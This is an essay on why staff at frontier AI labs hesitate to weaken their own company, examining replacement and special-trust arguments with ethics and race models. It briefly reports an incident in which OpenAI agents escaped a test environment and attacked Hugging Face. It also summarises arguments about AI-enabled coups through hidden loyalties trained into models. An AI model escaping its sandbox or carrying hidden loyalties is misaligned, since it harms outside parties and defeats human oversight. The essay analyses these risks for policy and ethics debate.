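# Mission narratives that make frontier AI lab staff reluctant to weaken their own company

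## The labs, their missions and what staff could do to slow them

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all compete at or near that level. Staff at these companies often believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but that the world is safer if their own company leads than if a rival does. That belief gives them a reason, besides salary or friendship, to avoid anything that might slow the company down. The same belief has also led people to leave the labs and openly oppose them, as happened several times in 2026.

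Most of the public testimony comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders and former staff have written and spoken publicly, including under oath and to reporters, far more than their counterparts elsewhere. Conclusions about those two companies may not apply to Google or Meta, where AI research is part of a much older and larger business.

### Labs founded against other labs

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world, with start-up-style pay for the researchers if it worked. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces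 the full email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. A month after sending it, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals.

From the beginning, the plan involved winning a race, and the founders wanted to beat DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news".

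OpenAI's founders also expected the mission to help with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. The draft opening acknowledged that other employers would pay more, but expressed hope that the best people would care more about the goal and the structure. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the new team a large counteroffer. He suggested raising pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and reported that the recruits were cheerfully saying DeepMind's offers lacked "'do the right thing' on their side". According to Greg Brockman, another founder, the lab raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. OpenAI itself has since published part of this correspondence. Both belief in the mission and money gave recruits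 reason to choose OpenAI before it had produced anything, so it is hard to tell how much either mattered alone.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control AI. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on.

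Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. According to The Verge's account, copied at thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024), Musk resented that Altman had won the chief executive's post Musk wanted and had then kept the company's best models closed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted with the board to remove Altman in November 2023. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, away from commercial pressure.

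Principle and personal rivalry run together in these stories, and outsiders cannot weigh them precisely. But the result was the same each time. People who distrusted one lab started another, and the number of competitors went up. (People who drew the opposite conclusion, that the world needed fewer such labs, did not found any, so they leave no trace in a history of foundings.)

### Two arguments for being at the frontier

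The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why people worried about AI should build it. Their published explanations differ more than one might expect.

OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 Charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter justifies building AGI as a way to influence how it changes society. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have that influence, because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. It gives no further argument for this.

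OpenAI's charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. However, OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival counted as value-aligned, so if it did not want to stop, it could always decide that the rival did not qualify.

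Still, the clause establishes in principle that OpenAI's mission is separate from its lead. OpenAI counts the mission as fulfilled if its work helps someone else reach the goal, and under some conditions the mission requires the company to give up its lead. An employee who argued for giving up the lead under those conditions would be following the Charter as written.

It is harder to say whether the promise still stands. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. Clause 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the Charter, which the clause describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out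 the mission. Delaware's announcement in Delaware News (2025) lists a similar commitment. Critics of the conversion called this an important concession in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and read it as a fresh commitment to stop and assist. They also noted that the promise is missing from the corporation's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding.

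Six months later Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the stop-and-assist promise, and Altman does not mention the Charter. The closest passage anticipates periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to anything if a rival pulls ahead. Euronews (2026) took the new text to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work, though the Charter was still on its website that month with the clause intact. By September Not For Private Gain (2026) was asking the company to confirm whether it remained committed to the promise and to explain how it would carry it out. It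 seems doubtful that OpenAI would act on the clause, although it formally remains in place.

Anthropic argued that safety research needs large models. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the most serious safety problems may only arise in systems near human level, and nobody can make much progress on them without such systems to study. Some safety methods only work on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training against a set of written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

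Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act, and conceded that its own work on AI might bias its view that progress is rapid.

The essay contains a counterpart to OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. Anthropic sketched a range of scenarios, from one in which existing techniques are nearly sufficient to one in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In the worst case, its role would be to "sound the alarm" and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less bad case, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Since the signs of such a scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should act as though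 it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which depends on a rival's progress and character, Anthropic's position depends on what researchers learn about the technology. Neither company named an outside party to decide when its conditions had been met.

*Core views* was still on Anthropic's website in August 2026, but the company has since changed. In 2023 Anthropic said that it had held back the first version of its model, Claude, and had begun deploying it once the gap to the public state of the art was smaller. It now releases frontier models itself. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company seeks "a race to the top on safety", Anthropic's name for a strategy of succeeding at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) organises the company's work under five goals, including solving the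 technical problems of AI safety and keeping democracies in the lead in AI. None of the five headings mentions halting development. Anthropic still makes its 2023 research argument, but it now adds arguments about setting a commercial example and about national advantage, both of which favour staying ahead more directly than the original did.

### Two claims that people run together

A mission narrative is a shared account of why the company's existence and success are good for the world. It may differ from the official mission statement, which can itself change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Staff behaviour depends on the version that staff believe and repeat to each other.

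These narratives depend mainly on two claims. The replacement claim is that if the lab slows down or stops, a less careful rival will take its place. The special-trust claim is that the world can rely on this lab, and perhaps no other, to build advanced AI safely.

A person can accept the replacement claim without accepting special trust, or the reverse. In his 2015 email, Altman comes close to making only the replacement claim. He says AI is coming anyway, so someone other than Google should build it, which is a loose standard for who that should be. An engineer today might think that no company, including their own, can build superintelligence safely, and stay because the next company in line is worse. That engineer accepts the replacement claim and rejects special trust. Another engineer might think that only their own lab has the competence and character for the job, but also that it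 has a two-year lead. This engineer accepts special trust but has no reason to fear that a three-month delay would let another lab get there first.

The two claims are arguments against different measures. The replacement claim is an argument against slowing down alone. It does not apply to a law that slows every lab equally, and it gives staff no reason to prefer their employer to an equally careful competitor. The special-trust claim is a weak argument against a delay when the lab is far ahead, but it is an argument against strengthening a competitor or letting outsiders overrule the lab's judgement. Someone who believes both claims will see almost anything that weakens the company as dangerous.

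OpenAI's texts are hard to reconcile with a strong special-trust claim. The stop-and-assist clause presupposes that another project could deserve help. Altman wrote in April 2026 that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." In OpenAI's November 2026 *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but anyone who believes the special-trust claim would have to regard much of that competition as a hazard.

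### What staff can do

A weakening action is anything staff do that could slow the company or cost it money, talent, reputation or freedom of action. The term carries no verdict. Some weakening actions would make the world safer and some would not, and the replacement claim is precisely a reason to think that many would not. The main ones are these:

- Arguing inside the company for a delay, whether of a release, a training run or a test.
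- Refusing a task, and accepting the consequences for one's job.
- Resigning in public and giving reasons, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026.
- Reporting a concern to a regulator. At OpenAI, staff have something specific to report against, since the two attorneys general extracted 20 concessions from the company.
- Backing a law that the company opposes, by signing a letter or testifying.
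- Siding with the board when it tries to restrain or remove executives. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff did the reverse and signed a letter demanding that the board resign.

Recommending a halt to a test can matter as much as more dramatic action. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and had advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Advice to stop would have been a very ordinary weakening action, delaying testing by some days, and it might have prevented trouble serious enough for a criminal investigation. The responders' advice may have had nothing to do with the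 mission, but it shows how much can depend on whether fairly junior staff feel free to recommend a halt.

Boards depend on staff too. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested delays twice and that its questions had delayed other models. But its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. It presumably learns much of what it knows from company employees.

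### Why leaders need staff to cooperate

Outside enforcement of a lab's mission is weak. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think the governance structure in Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding. When the law leaves this much room, whether a lab keeps to its mission depends a good deal on what its staff will go along with.

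*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians. Any of them could refuse, and that possibility restrained even leaders who never faced open refusal. AI systems that can do the same work weaken this restraint. A lab leader who wanted to misuse advanced AI, for example by training a hidden loyalty into the company's models or keeping the strongest system for private use, would currently need skilled staff to carry out the plan and keep quiet about it. As AI takes over more of the research and engineering, the leader needs fewer of them.

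This argument draws on history and extrapolation, and it does not depend on any current executive having such plans. Its premise about skilled staff fits what two of OpenAI's founders believed. Musk told the company's first employees that a company's output is "the vector sum of the people within it", and Sutskever wrote in 2016 that top people produce the powerful ideas while large computing clusters matter less. People who are that hard to replace can make demands. Anthropic said in 2023 that models which write code were making its researchers more productive, and each further gain makes it easier for a lab to lose a researcher who objects.

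Even so, staff are an imperfect check. They can only refuse to take part in what they can see, and in a company the size of Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 people, most see only a small part of the work. They can also use their leverage to protect a leader from the people whose job is to supervise that leader. The mission narrative affects how willing staff are to restrain a company, but automation could take away their ability to do it. If Davidson and colleagues are right about where automation is heading, that willingness matters most in the years before the work can continue without staff.

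## "If we stop, someone worse will take our place"

Staff have little reason to restrain their lab if they think somebody worse would simply take its place. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers at AI companies who want to do right by the world but feel trapped in a race, where less conscientious people will take over if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. This dilemma depends on believing that AI is dangerous, and Benton, who worked at Anthropic until August 2026, reports that many colleagues there are terrified by the systems they are building.

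The replacement claim settles the dilemma in favour of carrying on. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever this lab does.
2. If this lab slows down or stops, a rival will fill the gap.
3. That rival would be less careful.
4. This lab's taking part does not itself make the race faster or more dangerous.
5. So the lab should stay in the race and stay strong.

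The fourth premise is easy to forget, but the argument fails without it, because a careful lab that greatly sped up the race could do more harm than the reckless one it displaced.

### A chemist for whom every premise is true

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of reasoning long before AI labs existed. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defended the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good or bad its consequences are, and Bernard Williams attacked it, partly through the story of a chemist called George.

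Bernard Williams tells the story of George, who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. In the retelling on a University of Notre Dame course page, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, the older chemist replies that he is not keen on it either, but that the work will continue even if George refuses. In Williams's story, the job would then go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

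Williams stipulates the first three premises, and the fourth is safe to assume because one junior chemist will not set off an arms race. Anyone who counts only consequences should therefore tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

Williams doubted that this could be right, for two connected reasons. The first concerns what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. In his other example, a captain offers to free nineteen of twenty captives if a visitor, Jim, will shoot one of them himself. If Jim refuses, a man called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams grants that Jim may in some sense be responsible for the outcome if he refuses, but denies that Jim would make the killings happen, because Pedro has intentions of his own.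 Williams adds that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

The other reason concerns integrity. People build their lives around commitments, and one of Williams's examples is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. If George must drop that commitment whenever a worse man wants the job, the worse man's plans determine what George does with his life. Williams anticipated the reply that George is putting his squeamishness ahead of other people's interests. He answered that George's reluctance expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, so it cannot simply be weighed as an unpleasant feeling.

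How far this applies to frontier lab employees depends on what they are committed to. An engineer who believes nobody should build superintelligence, but builds it because others would anyway, is in George's position. A researcher who is mainly committed to making AI safe, and who thinks the work requires access to the largest models, is not obviously betraying anything by joining.

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, defended judging actions by their consequences. Glover observed that most people would not take the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously in many cases, but that it is very hard to challenge for anyone who decides mainly by consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course at Pomona College, Glover held that an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But Glover thought that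 people reach that verdict far too easily.

One of the errors Glover identified is a "size illusion", in which a donor notices that one gift will not end a famine and concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone, although it may save a life. Another error is to treat very small harms as no harm. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager could notice one missing bean, but every villager loses a whole lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch's worth. On this view, an engineer whose work moves a dangerous project forward imperceptibly has still done a share of whatever harm results.

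Glover also pointed to effects that spiral, as when a party loses a few voters, looks weaker and then loses more. Similarly, a refusal that changes nothing by itself can start a process that does. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Williams set aside the influence of example in George's case because George was not in a public enough position for others to follow. That reason doesn't apply to a famous AI lab, because investors and founders elsewhere notice when a company founded on fear of AI decides that it may build AI. Researchers at the lab also notice when a colleague refuses.

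Glover also argued that if people generally believed that wrongs are acceptable when they make no difference, they would use this belief to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. One solution would be to keep the principle secret from all but the few who would apply it honestly. Companies, by contrast, repeat their mission narratives to thousands of employees, including many whose salaries give them a reason to find the argument convincing.

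### Will somebody build it anyway?

Outside a thought experiment, the premises need support. There is a good case for the first. Several rich companies are building the most capable models they can, and none of them can stop the others by stopping itself. The claim is much easier to defend now than when Altman made it in his 2015 email to Musk, because DeepMind had few serious rivals then.

The argument is easier to defend partly because OpenAI's founders believed it and added another lab to the race. Its premise is a forecast about what people will choose, and the people who cite it are among those choosing. As Benton puts it, "this is technology that we are choosing to build". Williams's remark about the captain also applies here. Each lab treats its rivals' plans as fixed, so all of them can say they have no alternative.

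A defender can fairly reply that this is history, and that an engineer deciding what to do in 2026 has to start from the competitors that exist. But the premise also ignores timing. Somebody may well build superintelligence eventually, but whether they do it in 2028 or 2040 still matters, because researchers could use the years in between to make it safer. Benton thinks even holding AI progress at today's pace could be a win, but sees a lack of political will, and of legal cover for companies that would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

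The premise that a rival would fill the gap is strongest where the labs are close together. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead to use for safety work. If that is right, a rival could reach the same capabilities within weeks of Anthropic stopping, so stopping would gain the world very little time.

But a lead that short is also worth little to the people defending it, and there is some evidence that rivals could not catch up at once. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described the redactions as aimed at information that "could accelerate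 other AI developers". Anthropic presumably believes it knows things its rivals would need time to discover. It is therefore more useful to know how long a rival would take to fill the gap than whether it would. This could be several months for some techniques and no time for others.

People who leave a job are also usually only partly replaced. In George's story another chemist is waiting for the job. A lab that loses a good engineer can also hire another, but perhaps not one as good, and perhaps only by taking someone from a competitor, which then has a gap to fill.

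The argument works only if the rival is much more careless, because if two labs are nearly equally dangerous, it hardly matters which of them leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still be insufficient. CA23 credits Anthropic with models that misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's, and with probably having improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Improving competitors' practices is good for the world, but it weakens the premise, because every practice that rivals copy narrows the gap between them and Anthropic. Competition also narrows the gap by weakening Anthropic's own safety work. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

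### What taking part does to the race

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab leads when AI becomes very powerful, and 20% if its rival leads. The careful lab has a 30% chance of leading if it holds back and a 50% chance if it takes part fully.

- Hanging back: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.
- Taking part: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

Taking part lowers the total risk by two percentage points, which is an enormous benefit if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But if the lab's participation also speeds up the race and thereby adds more than two points of risk, the total risk rises and the lab should not have taken part.

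The gain is the change in the chance of leading multiplied by the difference in risk between the two labs. Here that is 20% of 10 points, or 2 points. If the rival's risk were 12% instead of 20%, taking part would reduce the risk by only 0.4 points, and even a slight acceleration would cancel that. If the rival's risk were 40%, the reduction would be 6 points. People who disagree only about the difference in risk can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the lab should exist.

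The example also shows why an individual's contribution matters. Suppose one engineer raises the careful lab's chance of leading by a hundredth of a percentage point. That lowers the total risk by one part in 100,000, which for eight billion people means 80,000 expected lives saved. Dismissing so small a change in risk as negligible would be Glover's size illusion on a very large scale. The same multiplication applies to the harm if the engineer's work mainly speeds up the race.

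*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how such a race adds danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and teams gain little by taking fewer precautions.

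"Enmity", written *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, and at 1 it regards a rival's working AI as no better than a disaster. Enmity can be high even between teams that don't hate each other, if they think the world would go very badly with the other side in charge.

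In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous when that happens, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

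With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster, and a third team raises it to 67%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. These figures come from a deliberately crude model and are not predictions about real labs, but the direction of each effect is easy to explain. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless, and greater enmity makes teams willing to take more risk to win.

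The model's most surprising result concerns information. For two teams with *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks because it knows it can't win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so it is less careful when that team is close behind. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at half enmity, in the lower row, but less safe at full enmity with a larger *µ*.

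Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the case of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Today's labs publish test scores and can try each other's products on the day of release, so they are probably much nearer to the public case, with several teams close together. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build. Benton similarly wants labs to disclose more about their progress, because outsiders will not act on a danger they cannot see.

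The model gives the replacement claim limited support. It assumes that all teams have the same character and that their precautions depend on their position in the race, so it includes no lab that stays careful under pressure. A defender of Anthropic or OpenAI could fairly object that real organisations differ in character, and that the model leaves out anything a leading lab might do to influence laws or rivals.

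The argument still fails when the labs have different safety levels. A team that believes its rival takes fewer precautions has a reason to cut its own to win, even if it feels no enmity. In the invented example above, suppose the careful lab trims its precautions so that its own risk rises from 10% to 11% and its chance of leading rises from 50% to 60%. Total risk falls from 15% to 14.6%, so the cut looks responsible. If the rival then makes a similar cut, its risk rises to 21% and the chances return to even. Total risk is now 16%, higher than before either lab moved. Both labs could repeat this reasoning many times without taking a step they would recognise as reckless.

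### Has Anthropic sped up the race?

Much of the argument about the fourth premise concerns Anthropic, because worry about the race led its founders to enter it. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing progress forward as desirable.

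Zarkesh's letter concerns the company's intentions, but the rate at which models improved is evidence of its effects. The blogger nostalgebraist examined that rate in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. The analysis used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many capability tests. The best available models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time that "reasoning" models appeared. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no such change that year. For Anthropic's first few years, the public record fits its claim that it was keeping up with a pace others had set.

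That changed in late 2025. Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast as before, and since its earlier pace had been slightly higher than OpenAI's, it is now improving faster than OpenAI and has taken the lead at the frontier. METR's findings are similar. Its main estimate, reported by the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of this. Their review ran from mid-August to late October 2026. During that period, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

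If AI is now speeding up AI research, Anthropic is doing more than adding one competitor to the race. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's results with a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI with little human direction) while racing to achieve it first (*Anthropic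 is Not a Safe AI Company*, Center for AI Safety, 2026).

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it began training reasoning models at large scale, which OpenAI had started doing a year earlier. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before. If so, Anthropic has mostly caught up with a change that was coming anyway, and its participation adds less danger than the doubling suggests.

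Neither reading shows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. If Anthropic is close behind, its competitors may release models sooner and spend more on the next ones, and that effect would appear in their figures. The calm record of 2024 therefore does not prove that Anthropic had no effect then, and we cannot tell from the fast record of 2026 how much today's pace would slow without it. Still, a company that sets the pace has a much harder time claiming that it does not affect it. The fourth premise was reasonable to believe about Anthropic in 2024, but by late 2026 the company's defenders do better to drop it and argue that the benefits of leading outweigh the acceleration. CA23 lists one such benefit, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. That may be true, but the strength of the argument depends on what the company uses its influence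 for.

### Working at a lab and protecting it

People often treat "it is permissible to work here" and "I should do nothing that weakens the company" as the same conclusion. When its premises hold, the argument gives good support to the first but much less to the second.

The invented example shows how they differ. With the careful lab taking part, total risk is 15%. An employee proposes a delay for further testing, which would lower the lab's chance of leading from 50% to 48% and its own risk from 10% to 9%. Total risk would then be 0.48 × 9% + 0.52 × 20%, or about 14.7%, so the delay would weaken the company but make the world slightly safer. A law that cut both labs' risk by two percentage points without changing their chances of leading would lower total risk to 13%, even if it cost the company a great deal of money.

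If the delay instead cut the lab's chance of being in the lead to 40%, total risk would rise to 15.6% and the delay would be a mistake. An employee therefore has to look at the particular action. Getting from "stay" to "never weaken" requires a further premise, that any loss of strength by the company harms the world more than the action helps it. Nothing in the original argument supports that premise. It would also make the lead useless for safety, since the lab could never give up any of it to be careful. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification Anthropic seemed to require for any decision that risked falling behind.

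In the case of resignation, the replacement claim applies to the individual employee. If the company can easily find another engineer, a resignation barely weakens it, so loyalty to the mission gives the engineer little reason to stay. Losing an engineer who is hard to replace could damage the careful lab, but that engineer also has unusual power to change how the lab behaves by threatening to leave. A manager cannot consistently claim both that the work would go on without an employee and that the mission would suffer if the employee left.

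Nate Soares is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), observes that leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance of human extinction and excuse themselves by claiming that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that can be moral, but argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

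This objection works even against someone who accepts all four premises. A person who says "somebody will build it anyway" is citing a regrettable fact, and should want it to change. If George takes the weapons job and spends his evenings campaigning for a treaty to ban such weapons, his excuse is believable. It is no longer believable if he campaigns against the treaty because it would close the laboratory.

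Taken literally, "everything in your power" is too much to ask of anyone, and a junior engineer has little power over the circumstances. A more modest standard would require people who rely on the excuse to speak plainly about the danger and support measures that would let every lab slow down together. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei called publicly for a slower pace. But Soares complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Jacob Coxon's resignation had really been about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reviewed a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic and judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

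Even the modest version of the argument conflicts with the rule against weakening the company, because measures that would slow every lab will usually set back the employees' own lab to some extent. Employees who stay because no lab can stop the race alone have a particular reason to accept that setback, since such a measure would remove the condition that justifies their staying.

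## "Only our lab can be trusted to build it safely"

To accept the replacement claim, staff only have to think that the next lab in line is worse than theirs. People who hold the special-trust claim think something more flattering about their own lab, and they can mean at least three things by it:

- "We are somewhat more careful than the average rival."
- "We are the most careful lab."
- "Only we can do it safely."

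People easily slide from one version of this claim to the next, because good evidence for the mildest version makes the boldest feel more plausible too. But the versions justify very different behaviour.

### What each version justifies

Suppose five labs are competing, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, 12%, 15%, 28% or 35%, depending on which lab leads when AI becomes very powerful. (These numbers are also invented.) Staff at the 15% lab can truthfully say that they are more careful than their average rival, whose figure is about 21%. But the world would be safer if their lab dropped out and the 10% lab led instead.

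Staff at the 10% lab can say that they are the most careful. Losing the lead to the 12% lab would raise the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. That is a large increase, but a good law or a few months of extra testing could reduce the risk by more. Nobody at the five labs can say that only their lab can build frontier AI safely, because the 12% lab is nearly as careful as the 10% lab, and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is not safe by any ordinary standard.

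| What staff might conclude | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Work here and not at a typical competitor | The lab is more careful than average |
| Don't pause alone | The lab is more careful than whichever lab would take the lead |
| Never stop competing in order to help another lab | No other lab could be nearly as careful |
| Oppose a law that slows every lab equally | The law is bad for some other reason, since it leaves the order of the labs unchanged |
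| Don't let regulators or evaluators overrule the lab | The lab's judgement is better than theirs |
| Protect the lead at almost any cost | Only this lab can do it safely |

Being the most careful lab is no argument against outside control, because regulators are not competing to build AI. The issue became practical in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. He wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government must be able to take a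 model down first and argue about it later, since some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible. Someone could side with Cimino because they distrust government, but believing that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI is not a reason to do so.

### Amodei's case for Anthropic

Dario Amodei gave the fullest public defence of one lab's special role in a long reply on X on 21 October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calvin had complained two days earlier that Anthropic's response to the outcry over the leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

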